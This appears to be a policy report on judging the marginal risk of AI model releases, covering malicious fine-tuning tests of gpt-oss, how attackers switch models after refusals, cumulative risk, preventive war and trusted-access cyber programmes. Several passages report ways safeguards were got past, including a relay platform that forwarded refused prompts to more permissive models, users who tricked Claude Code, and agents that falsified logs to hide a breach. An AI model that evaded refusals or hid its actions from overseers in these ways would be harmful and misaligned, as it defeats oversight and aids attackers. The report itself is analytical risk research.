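The non-profit SecureBio helped run four further tests. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

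The cybersecurity training achieved little. The model's score on professional-level competition problems rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve three-quarters of the professional-level problems. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code on a private machine, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

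OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High level in either field. The company also judged that the release might add slightly to available biological capabilities but would not significantly advance them, so it published the weights.

The baselines affected these results in opposite directions. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open-weight models the same malicious training, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over them. But in biology they also compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that does not refuse, as an upper limit on what attackers might get by evading o3's safeguards. If those safeguards worked well, attackers had a weaker alternative, and gpt-oss added more than this comparison suggests. In the example with two suppliers, this is like comparing B with the 8 attackers who could use an unguarded A instead of the 2 who could use the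 guarded one. The comparison with other open-weight models therefore deserves more weight.

The tests may also have missed part of what gpt-oss could do, because the training sets were small, the tools were basic, and OpenAI did not restore the hazardous material it had filtered out of the original training data. No one estimated how many attackers would switch to gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues used test scores as their only measure of added risk, but acknowledged that other qualities, such as how easy a model is to retrain or run, could matter.

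In the opinion piece *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call OpenAI's approach sensible on its face but "based on a moving target". They write that within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba had released open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. Any later developer could include all three companies' models in its baseline of existing options.

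More recent guidance still relies on such comparisons. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, standard tests for those that match them, and simplified tests for those well below. This is a practical way to divide limited testing capacity, but as closed models improve, an open-weight model of a given ability moves into a lighter testing category, even if attackers can't get the newest closed models to help them. They partly allow for change by asking developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change to a model's training, tools or form of release.

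### How attackers choose a model

Attackers don't always want the most capable model. The hackers TeamT5 follows preferred DeepSeek, which is cheap and lightly guarded, to Kimi K3. NDTV also reports that, according to TeamT5, state-affiliated Chinese groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine work and to develop malicious software.

These findings suggest that an assessor should include running costs in the fourth step, because a better model that costs too much may attract few attackers. They don't show how many of the extra attacks AI caused, since the groups might have expanded for other reasons. TeamT5 couldn't always identify the model, and Kimi K3's weights had been public for only a few weeks, so hackers may have started using it later.

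Some of the hackers still used well-guarded American models. NDTV reports that a company selling hacking software used ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank, and that another group tricked Claude Code into helping it inside a Taiwanese technology company. These attackers apparently found the help worth the extra effort, so there was still misuse for the American safeguards to prevent, even with DeepSeek available.

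Other attackers can switch models with very little effort. ARTEX is a *harness*, software that gives a model tools and divides a job among several agents. According to iTnews, its documentation suggests it can use models from Anthropic or OpenAI, or any service compatible with OpenAI's programming interface. In October 2026, security researchers disclosed three prominent ARTEX campaigns. In one, a China-linked group that the security firm CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda targeted more than 200 organisations in 11 days. ARTEX ran mostly on DeepSeek, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks*.

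A group with this kind of software may need to change little more than its settings to move to another supplier after a refusal, so an assessor should assume that most such groups would switch. The campaign does not show that Vapor Panda changed models because one refused, or how well the group would have done without AI. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had gone on to work inside nine organisations, using familiar methods under a human operator's direction. But it had not seen the group use AI before, and the group's list of targets had grown. AI may therefore have helped mainly by increasing the number of attempts, which a test of success rates alone would miss.

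ARTEX's developer withdrew the code in October because of the misuse. Copies still circulate, including a commercial edition, so the withdrawal probably did little to stop existing users.

### Refusals, and what happens after them

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a comparison by the safety non-profit SaferAI. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test. SaferAI, like CAISI, put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind on ability. The weaker model may therefore be more useful to someone who simply asks for help with such a task.

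The comparison is less informative about persistent attackers, because a model that refuses a plain request may still comply later. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian user, but that its safeguards were less consistent when the same user's requests were less obviously malicious. According to The Next Web, the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of general methods for bypassing the safeguards of two other closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. SaferAI could not finish its cyber test on Claude, so it could not measure how much help an attacker would get after overcoming the refusals.

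Some of the clearest evidence of displacement comes from biology. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) describes one case involving a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic's filter blocked the request, but the user had reached Claude through an intermediary platform that bypassed regional restrictions. When Claude refused a prompt, the platform automatically sent it to models with more permissive safeguards. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks, but the operator came back under new identities.

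On such a platform, displacement happens without the user choosing it, or perhaps even noticing. Still, the case shows only that refused requests went elsewhere. Anthropic would not normally see another company's answer, so it is hard to know whether the other models gave any useful help.

In another case, Anthropic's filters blocked a researcher planning work on bird flu from using its more capable models, so the researcher used weaker Claude models for several weeks and thousands of messages. The safeguards reduced the quality of the help but did not end it. A supplier that tightens access to its newest model should count its own older models among the existing options.

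These cases don't show how many people want to make biological weapons. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the users were working scientists and that Anthropic said it could not assert that they intended harm. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that Anthropic also found about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity in a 30-day period. Some or all of them may have been legitimate, so the formula should not use 35 as the monthly number of attackers. The cases are more useful for estimating how people respond to a refusal.

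### Misuse that suppliers cannot see

Most of the criminal use of AI that investigators have documented involves closed models, according to RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), a commentary from a British defence and security think tank. Criminals may prefer closed models, or they may be easier to catch there because the supplier can see their requests.

If investigators detect misuse of closed models more often than misuse of open-weight models, documented cases can make the less misused type look like the more misused one. Suppose attackers misuse closed models 300 times and open-weight models 600 times. If investigators detect half of the closed-model cases and 5 per cent of the open-weight cases, they will document 150 and 30 respectively. Closed models would then appear to account for five times as much misuse as open-weight models, when they actually account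 for half as much.

Even a closed supplier's figures are incomplete. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity, but that count leaves out any that its automated safeguards and investigators missed. Anthropic also warns that the cases in its September 2026 report are its most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. They show what some attackers manage to do, but can't be used to estimate how often attackers do it.

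A supplier cannot always tell what a ban achieved. Anthropic banned a user, probably a consultant working with Mali's intelligence service, who had used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million phone SIM cards. The ban cut off Claude's engineering help, but the finished system ran on local models without Claude. A weapons group in Yemen had also built simulation software that worked without Claude before Anthropic banned the group. A ban prevents less misuse if the user already has a working product.

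Evidence about open-weight misuse mostly comes from logs and scripts that investigators recover, so it tends to cover careless attackers. Tse and colleagues suggest looking for indirect evidence in misuse of comparable hosted models, which may resemble misuse of downloaded ones, and in the altered versions that people upload to public sites. Neither source gives a reliable total, because attackers who choose a hosted model may differ from those who avoid one, and a count of altered versions doesn't show how many people run them or why.

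Sometimes even the user does not know which model handled a request. Anthropic describes a criminal reseller that offered cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details. Because records of model use are this unreliable, an assessor should calculate the result for several plausible shares of attackers who switch models and publish the range.

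### How small additions build up

The main flaw of the method is that every release can pass while the total risk keeps growing. Suppose the present level of risk is 100 and each new release adds 10 per cent to the risk already present. After ten releases the risk is

100 × 1.1^10 ≈ 259,

or about 2.6 times what it was at the start.

| Release | Risk before | Risk after | Increase over the previous level | Increase over the starting level |
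|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 110 | 121 | 10% | 21% |
| Fifth | 146 | 161 | 10% | 61% |
| Tenth | 236 | 259 | 10% | 159% |

A rule that allows any increase of up to 10 per cent would allow all ten releases. It would also let a single developer reach an increase of 61 per cent through five successive releases that each add 10 per cent, even though the rule would block the same increase in a single release.

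The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to the story of a frog that stays in water as it is slowly heated to a boil, and advises companies and regulators to decide how much total risk is tolerable before they consider marginal risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could let risk grow exponentially. It considers open weights the worst case, because nobody can withdraw the earlier models that raised the baseline. Wallace and colleagues make the same point about their own method and say that open-weight developers should also consider absolute risk.

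Real releases need not follow the table. Models that give attackers nothing better or cheaper than they already have add no risk, however many are released. Risk must also grow more slowly eventually, because the number of attackers and victims is limited. Better defences can offset this growth. In this example, the total would stay roughly level if defenders reduced the risk by 9 per cent between releases.

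NTIA's third condition counts only risk beyond that of weights already public, so it has this flaw if a developer uses it as a test for release. NTIA itself did not use it that way, and wrote that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another unsafe open model. The baseline risk can rise even faster where companies loosen their own safeguards after a rival's release, as some of their policies allow.

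### Fixed baselines and joint accounts

One fix is to measure every release against the same starting point. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the risk in a world without language models, estimated from historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgement. Against a fixed starting level of 100, the tenth release in the table would show an increase of 159 per cent instead of 10. If society would tolerate an increase of at most 50 per cent, the fifth release would exceed that limit.

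A fixed baseline gets harder to estimate over time. Historical records can show roughly how much fraud there was before language models became common, but not how much there would be today without them, because criminals, victims and defences would all have changed anyway. The error in the estimate may eventually exceed the effect of the release being assessed.

Measuring against a fixed baseline also holds the newest supplier responsible for risks that others have already created. Blocking the fifth release keeps the risk at 146 instead of 161, but cannot bring it back to 100. The public would lose all the benefits of that model to avoid a 10% increase in risk, although each of the four earlier suppliers had added the same percentage without objection. An assessor can show this by reporting both the increase over today's options and the total increase since the baseline. A supplier can use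 the first figure to see what its own restraint would achieve, and a government can use the second to judge whether the whole market has become too dangerous.

The baseline should still account for better defences. Tse and colleagues argue that the same model can be too risky for one society and acceptable for another that is better able to withstand attacks. If companies start patching twice as fast, the tolerable level of capability may rise. A rival's release of a dangerous model does not by itself justify raising that level.

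Another fix, joint accounting, adds up the effect of several suppliers' releases before dividing responsibility among them. In the earlier example, A is well guarded and 2 attackers succeed each month. Now suppliers B and C are each about to release an unguarded model with which the same 5 attackers could succeed. If each is sure the other will go ahead, each correctly calculates that its own release adds nothing, but the two releases together add 3 successes a month.

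Counting the two releases together would give all 3. One way to divide them between the suppliers is the *Shapley value* from game theory, which averages what each supplier adds over every possible order of release. B adds 3 if it releases first and nothing if it releases second, so its share is 1.5, and so is C's. The shares do not predict what would happen if only one supplier held back, but they prevent both suppliers from treating their releases as adding no misuse.

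Joint accounting needs common tests and a body that all the suppliers trust with the results. The tests would be expensive. Wallace and colleagues said that even OpenAI lacked the capacity to give every rival model the same malicious training. Suppliers would also have to reveal their unreleased models' dangerous abilities to that body. Tse and colleagues ask only that developers periodically review whether the cumulative growth in capability calls for a different release threshold. A developer can do this alone with public information, but the review will miss whatever rivals have not yet released.

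A shared limit on total risk can itself cause suppliers to race. If they agree that their releases together may raise the risk by no more than 50 per cent, each has a reason to publish before the others use up the allowance. Reserving a share for each supplier would remove that incentive, but someone would have to decide how much a newcomer gets. A supplier outside the agreement could still use up the whole allowance with one release, and the members would have to choose between withholding models that add little risk and abandoning the limit.

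## Judging the effect on conflict between states and armed groups

The marginal-risk formula multiplies the number of extra attacks a release causes by the average harm per attack. This is reasonable for fraud but not for attacks on a government that may retaliate, because the retaliation can do far more damage than the attack. Even a release that adds very few attacks could make a war more likely.

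Nobody seems to have measured whether access to AI makes wars more likely. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says there are still too few concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or prolong a war. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Assessors have to reason from theory, research on arms sales and a few incidents, so any probability of war they assign to a particular release is a guess.

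### How wide supply could lead to conflict

The most obvious way uncoordinated supply could increase conflict is by enabling more groups to attack. A cheap model that can break into networks may give an armed group or a poor state abilities it could never have hired people to provide. The number of possible conflicts also grows faster than the number of capable parties. Five parties form 10 pairs, and 20 form 190. Most pairs have no quarrel, though, and being able to break into networks does not enable an armed group to hold territory.

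Another route to conflict is that *a state may attack before it loses its lead* in military AI. If it expects a supplier to sell or publish something comparable, it may prefer to fight its rival while it is still ahead. This argument needs the most care, so it has its own part below.

Wide supply could also produce *attacks that nobody can trace to a state*. Suppose an attack would gain a state *G*, the victim's retaliation would cost it *P*, and the victim has a chance *α* of identifying it. The threat of retaliation deters the attack only if

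*αP* > *G*.

If an attacker stands to gain 10 and the punishment is 40, deterrence fails once the chance of identification falls below 25 per cent. Investigators often recognise a group by its home-made tools, but they lose that clue when hundreds of groups use the same model.

A recent case suggests that other clues survive. In October 2026 attackers broke into internet-connected refrigerator controllers at about 700 French supermarkets and the public blood bank, and set off long defrost cycles that spoiled the food, according to The Straits Times' *Bessent ties attacks on French fridges to Chinese AI model*. France blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Paris prosecutor cited internet addresses that led to machines in Iran and the attackers' use of Persian, according to the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal (世界新聞網). Iran's foreign minister rejected the accusation, according to Phoenix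 (凤凰网), a Chinese news site. The Ukrainian outlet European Pravda (Европейская правда) reported that the attacks took place in early October and that France summoned the Iranian ambassador on 9 November, so the public accusation came about a month after the attacks.

The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, then said that the attackers had used a Chinese model. *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI* (Yin, 2026) quotes a Chinese professor who objected that Bessent had offered no public technical evidence. The objection is fair, although the article appeared in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. If Bessent is right, using a widely available model did not hide the attackers. A more careful group could have avoided leaving those clues, or planted them to frame Iran.

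Some attacks have no state behind them. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models took part in the break-in at Hugging Face and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Both victims could ask an American company what had happened. If a similar agent from a rival state entered a military network during a crisis, the victim might not believe it was an accident.

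*Suppliers may have no means of restraining a customer in a crisis.* In October 1973 the United States was flying weapons to Israel, which helped it press Israel to let supplies through to an encircled Egyptian army. A company that hosts a model could have similar leverage, because it could suspend one side's accounts if it could identify them, but a company that has published the weights can't cut off access.

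### How it could make conflict less likely

Two rivals with equal abilities may deter each other. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz made the best-known version of this argument in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), which argues that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons would make states more cautious. Scott Sagan replied that military organisations have accidents and do not always calculate carefully.

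The argument fits cyber operations poorly. A state can show that it has missiles without making them useless, but if it reveals the software flaw it plans to exploit, the other side fixes it. Two sides with the same ability to attack may also be unequally vulnerable. A country where hospitals, banks and power stations depend on networks has more to lose than one where they don't, and a small armed group may have almost nothing worth attacking in return.

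Wide access also helps defenders search their own software for flaws and analyse break-ins, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2 after American models declined to help. Poorer countries benefit most from open weights because they may not qualify for a foreign company's trusted access programme. A state has less reason to launch or fear attacks that it expects to fail. How far this offsets the danger depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same model.

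### Why a state might fight before its rival catches up

War destroys things that both sides could have kept, so two rational states should usually be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, gives essentially two reasons why they may fail. States have an incentive to hide or exaggerate what they know about their own strength and resolve. They also cannot always commit to keeping a bargain, which is the source of preventive war.

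Suppose states A and B dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. A has better military AI and would have a 70 per cent chance of winning. War is then worth 60 to A (70 minus 10) and 20 to B (30 minus 10). Any peaceful division that gives A between 60 and 80 is better than war for both.

Now suppose B will obtain the same AI next year, which would cut A's chance of winning to 40 per cent. War would then be worth 30 to A and 50 to B, so B would never let A keep more than 50. B can promise A 75 today, but A knows that B will gain by breaking the promise once B is stronger. A can expect 60 from fighting now and at most 50 from waiting, so it fights.

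In general, let *p*₁ be A's chance of winning now, *p*₂ its chance later, *V* the value of the territory, and *c*ₐ and *c*_b the two sides' costs of war. Fighting now looks better to A when

(*p*₁ − *p*₂)*V* > *c*ₐ + *c*_b.

In the example, the left side is 30 and the right side is 20. The table changes only A's later chance of winning.

| A's later chance of winning | A's value of fighting now | The most A can keep by waiting | A's choice |
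|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 60 | 75 | Wait |
| 50% | 60 | 60 | Indifferent |
| 40% | 60 | 50 | Fight |
| 20% | 60 | 30 | Fight |

The cost of war matters as much as the change in the odds. If war cost each side 50, as it easily might between nuclear powers, A would get only 20 from fighting now and could keep up to 90 by waiting. The present balance of power matters less than people often assume. At the original cost of war, the range of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting is 20 wide whether A's chance of winning is 70 per cent or 50 per cent. In this model the danger comes from an expected change in the odds, so the period before the two sides become equal may be dangerous even if equality itself is safe.

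B can also try to buy peace in the meantime. If the territory yields an income worth *v* before B catches up, B can offer A all of it, and A then fights only when

(*p*₁ − *p*₂)*V* > (1 − *p*₁)*v* + *c*ₐ + *c*_b.

If *v* is 40, the right side rises to 32 and peace holds. This works best when the change is slow. With lags of four to seven months in cyber capability, B would have little time to compensate A for a loss that might last decades.

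Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that the same mechanism explains three apparently different cases: preventive war, pre-emptive attack where striking first brings an advantage, and disputes over things that affect future bargaining power. In each case, power may shift so far and so fast that the side about to gain power cannot make a believable promise.

### When the argument would hold for AI

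Preventive war makes sense only if the AI would greatly change the outcome of a war. A system that disables refrigerators would not, but one that could find submarines or disable an opponent's air defences might. Leaders may act on the belief that a system can do this before anyone knows whether it can. In September 2026 Bessent said that if China pulled away from the United States on AI, "nothing else would matter", according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. He was arguing for staying ahead, and nothing in his remarks suggested an attack, but a government that shared his view would put a very high value on *p*₁ − *p*₂.

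The leader must also see the change coming and believe that fighting would prevent it or settle the dispute first. If a supplier announces when it will publish a model's weights, the leader has a deadline. After the release, a strike cannot destroy every copy, so the leader has less reason to launch one. The leader could still attack the rival's data centres if the model needs scarce hardware. Instead of attacking the rival, the leader might put pressure on the supplier.

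The leading state's case for striking early depends on its rival being unable to reassure it. Two states could agree not to connect a model to certain weapons, but neither can easily check what the other does with a downloaded copy. An agreement that both could verify would weaken the case for striking early.

The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to a race for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. It argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state achieves superintelligence. The weaker state fears a permanent disadvantage, and wide supply might reduce that fear by keeping the leader's advantage small. But the same release could alarm the leading state. Which effect is larger depends on the two states, and a supplier cannot find out by testing its model.

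Publishing a model's weights may reduce the other problem Fearon describes, that rivals hide their strength from each other. Each side can download the model and see at least part of what its rival can do. But states can still hide their best systems and any changes they make to public ones.

The risk of preventive war seems a weak argument against releasing the cyber tools available now. It would be a much stronger argument against releasing a model that gave one side a clear military advantage, especially if a supplier planned to provide that model to the side's main rival.

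### What research on arms sales and war has found

Research on arms transfers is the nearest statistical evidence, and it does not give one answer for all countries.

David Kinsella's *Conflict in Context* (1994) tracked arms deliveries and hostile behaviour in developing-world rivalries during the Cold War to see whether deliveries helped predict later conflict. Soviet deliveries to Egypt and Syria tended to be followed by more conflict in the Middle East, but he did not find the same pattern for American deliveries to Israel. The recipient and the supplier both seem to matter, although results from a few rivalries with powerful patrons may not apply elsewhere.

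In *The Arms Trade and the Incidence of Political Violence in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2002), Cassady Craft and Joseph Smaldone analyzed data from 1967 to 1997 for the whole region. They used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an event while holding the others fixed, and found that countries that imported more arms were more likely to experience war.

Governments that expect war buy arms, which makes it hard to judge whether the arms themselves affect the risk of war. Imagine 100 countries, of which 20 expect a war. Half of those 20 get one, as do 5 per cent of the other 80. Sixteen countries in each group buy weapons, and the weapons have no effect. War still breaks out in about 28 per cent of the buyers and 8 per cent of the rest, so in a simple comparison, arms would appear to more than triple the risk.

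*The Build-up of Coercive Capacities* (Pamp, Rudolph and colleagues, 2018) tried to separate the effect of arms imports on civil conflict from the effect of expected conflict on arms imports by estimating both together. The data covered imports of major conventional weapons by 137 countries from 1953 to 2013, and the outbreak of violent conflict inside those countries. Arms imports did not generally cause civil conflict, but they did raise the chance of an outbreak in countries where conditions already favoured one. The weapons failed to deter the government's opponents in those countries and helped the dispute escalate.

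This is the best of the three designs for the purpose. It still depends on a correct model of governments' expectations, which nobody can observe directly. It also concerns conflict within countries, so it provides little evidence about preventive war between them.

As with arms transfers, the effect of supplying AI on conflict depends on who receives it. A supplier deciding whether to give a defence ministry trusted access to a cyber model should worry more if that government is close to war with its neighbour or its own citizens. Estimates of the size of the effect don't carry over from arms to AI, because a tank goes to one army, while published weights reach the government, the rebels and hospitals in both countries on the same day. Arms researchers can also count deliveries, but no register records which armed groups have downloaded a model or whether they use it.

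Releasing the model to every country at once also makes its effect on conflict difficult to study later, because researchers will have no group without it for comparison. They could compare countries that have the hardware and skilled people to use it with countries that don't, but the two groups differ in many other ways that affect war.

### Attack and defence as both sides invest more

Whether AI favours attackers or defenders can depend on how much both sides invest. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models ground invasions and cyberattacks. In these models, extra investment on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

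In a ground war, a small defending army can't cover its whole border. As both armies grow, the attacker can push more troops through the gaps, until the defender has enough soldiers to close them. Similarly, when both sides search software only a little, they tend to find different flaws, and the attacker can use the ones the defender missed. The defender finds nearly everything the attacker does once both search thoroughly.

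A simplified example shows the pattern. A program has 10 flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability *f*. The defender fixes what it finds before the attack. The chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is

1 − (1 − *f*(1 − *f*))^10.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker has a way in, if every fix is installed | Attacker has a way in, if 90% of fixes are installed |
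|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39% | 39% |
| 50% | 94% | 96% |
| 80% | 83% | 92% |
| 95% | 39% | 77% |
| 99% | 9% | 68% |

A new model that raises both sides from 5 to 50 per cent benefits attackers, while one that raises both from 80 to 99 per cent benefits defenders, though much less when some users don't install fixes. Slow patching therefore affects the risk of conflict as well as the amount of crime.

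Nobody knows where real software falls in this table. Anthropic's partners found thousands of flaws with Mythos Preview, which suggests that anyone who searched harder could have found many of them. Important programs may move into the range that favours the defender as their owners keep searching, but every new version can add flaws, and many organisations do not search at all. If the attacker finds 95 per cent of the flaws and the defender only 5 per cent, the attacker will almost certainly have a way in.

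The example also leaves out stolen passwords, deceived employees and the work that follows a break-in. Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument therefore supports helping defenders use a new capability early, but it gives weak grounds for predicting that wide release will favour them. If the attacker's advantage lasts for months, governments may be tempted to use it before it disappears.

### The US–China incident channel

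On 20 September 2026 the United States said it had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Business Standard's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to create a channel at their summit in Washington that week. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also planned an AI dialogue for November and a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

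In their short announcements, the White House referred to "SI incidents" and China's State Council to "AI incidents", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Bessent later described a direct channel for either government to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. By 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents it covered or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that Bessent's remarks on 10 November also left unclear whether the channel was operating yet.

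It is unclear from the public statements whether the channel covers attacks by third parties using American or Chinese models, though there are some signs that it might. Bessent said on "The Axios Show" that the talks had covered non-state groups using AI for cyber or biological threats, as Brown (2026) reported in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told VOA that incidents could include deliberate attacks as well as accidents. But discussing these threats does not oblige either country to send an alert about them, and Sisson was describing possibilities.

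The French case is a test for any definition. If Bessent is right, the incident involved a Chinese model, an Iranian state organisation and victims in Europe. A rule limited to non-state groups would not cover it, nor would one limited to attacks on the United States or China. Bessent made his accusation in a speech, and there is no public sign that either government used the channel.

Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their major AI companies report serious incidents. A company that hosts a model could then supply account records, but one whose model attackers have downloaded would have nothing to report, and its government might learn of the attack from the victim. Beijing could deny ordering the attack, but it would also do so if it had ordered it. The channel would be more useful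 if the victim could send technical evidence and the supplier's country could test whether the model was capable of what the attackers did.

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Even a firm promise would bind only the two governments' forces and would not stop an armed group from using a model that either country's companies had published.

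## Choosing what kind of access to give

Once a rival offers a dangerous capability, a supplier can no longer keep that capability from determined attackers by restricting its own model. But the kind of access it gives still affects how easily attackers get help and how well defenders can prepare.

### What each option achieves when a rival has the same capability

While only one supplier has a capability, *trusted access* gives vetted defenders a head start. Once a rival publishes a comparable model, attackers have the capability too, but vetted users still benefit from a model that doesn't refuse their work. Keeping the list of users short then makes less sense, because it excludes as many defenders as before but stops few attackers.

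A *public service with filters and monitoring* still stops attackers who don't bother to switch suppliers, and its records help investigators trace some of those who get through. But its filters also block legitimate work.

In August 2026, Anthropic introduced a narrower kind of service, described in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Mythos 5 scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested patches, but the customer cannot give the model instructions. Anthropic reasons that misuse is most dangerous when users can steer the model directly. The protection depends on customers scanning only their own code, since an attacker could use a list of flaws in someone else's.

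*Staged release* widens access in steps, so that the supplier can look for misuse between steps. When a rival has already released a comparable model, the supplier has less reason to go slowly, and it can learn from how people misuse the rival's model.

*Delaying open weights* protects people only until someone else publishes. If the supplier would publish after *D* months and the first rival after *L* months, defenders have

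min(*D*, *L*)

months to prepare. Suppose the rival will publish in five months and, as in the earlier example, defenders repair half of the remaining vulnerable systems every two months. A supplier that publishes after three months leaves 35 per cent of systems exposed, and one that waits five months leaves 18 per cent. Waiting eight months also leaves 18 per cent exposed when attackers get the capability. The extra three months help only if the rival's model is weaker, or harder to run.

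With *immediate open weights*, the supplier gives up control over misuse from the first day, but users can inspect and adapt the model, keep their data on their own machines, and go on using it if the supplier changes its terms. If a rival has already published an equally good model, users already have most of these benefits, so a second release may add little risk and little benefit.

### GPT-2 and the first staged release

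OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text, on 14 February 2019. The company worried that people would use the model to produce deceptive text in bulk, so it published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, and held back the largest, with 1.5 billion. It released a 355-million-parameter version in May and a 774-million-parameter version in August while it studied possible misuse.

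Others were copying GPT-2 before OpenAI published the full model. In June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said he had built his own version of the full model and planned to publish it, but he changed his mind after discussing it with OpenAI and others. On 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, recent graduates of Brown University, published a model of the same size, which they said had taken about $50,000 of cloud computing to train. OpenAI published the full GPT-2 on 5 November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

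OpenAI's caution therefore delayed public access to the capability by about six months, until outsiders published a substitute. One outsider was persuaded to hold back, but others published anyway. The lack of visible misuse doesn't show whether the delay was useful, because GPT-2 may have been too weak to help anyone much. The episode does show that a supplier should base its release schedule on what others can do, and review it whenever someone else comes close to matching its model.

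### Mythos Preview and OpenAI's verified defenders

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations. The purpose, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), was to find and fix flaws in important software before similar abilities spread to less careful suppliers. The 11 outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic said it would need better safeguards against dangerous outputs before it could offer such models widely, and it planned to try those safeguards first on a less capable model.

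In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers to power, water and health services. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they all had code that could cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

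These criteria make sense when time is short, because one fix to widely used software protects everyone who installs it. But they leave out most defenders. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations to need the most advanced cyber tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying for access to Mythos Preview.

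OpenAI began with a wider programme. A week after the Mythos announcement, it said in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was extending trusted access to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. The company considered it neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and preferred identity checks and objective criteria that it could gradually automate.

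OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels of access in place by May. In its example, a user asks for a working attack on a published flaw to check that a repair works. The ordinary GPT-5.5 service refuses, but a verified defender gets the code. If the defender asks to run the attack against a live website, GPT-5.5 refuses, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber, to which access is more restricted, agrees.

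In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for specialised work such as developing attacks to test a system. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the results of an internal test of how often each model responds to advanced cyber requests:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
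| GPT-5.6 Sol, public service | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue removes the outer filters, but the model's trained refusals remain, so for the most sensitive work Blue users get hardly more than the public does. The test measured the model's willingness to respond, not its skill. OpenAI controls access to both tiers through identity checks, monitoring, legal declarations and limits on approved uses. Since September it has also required individual users to log in with a hardware security key, to guard against account theft, which would give a criminal all the permissions of a vetted user.

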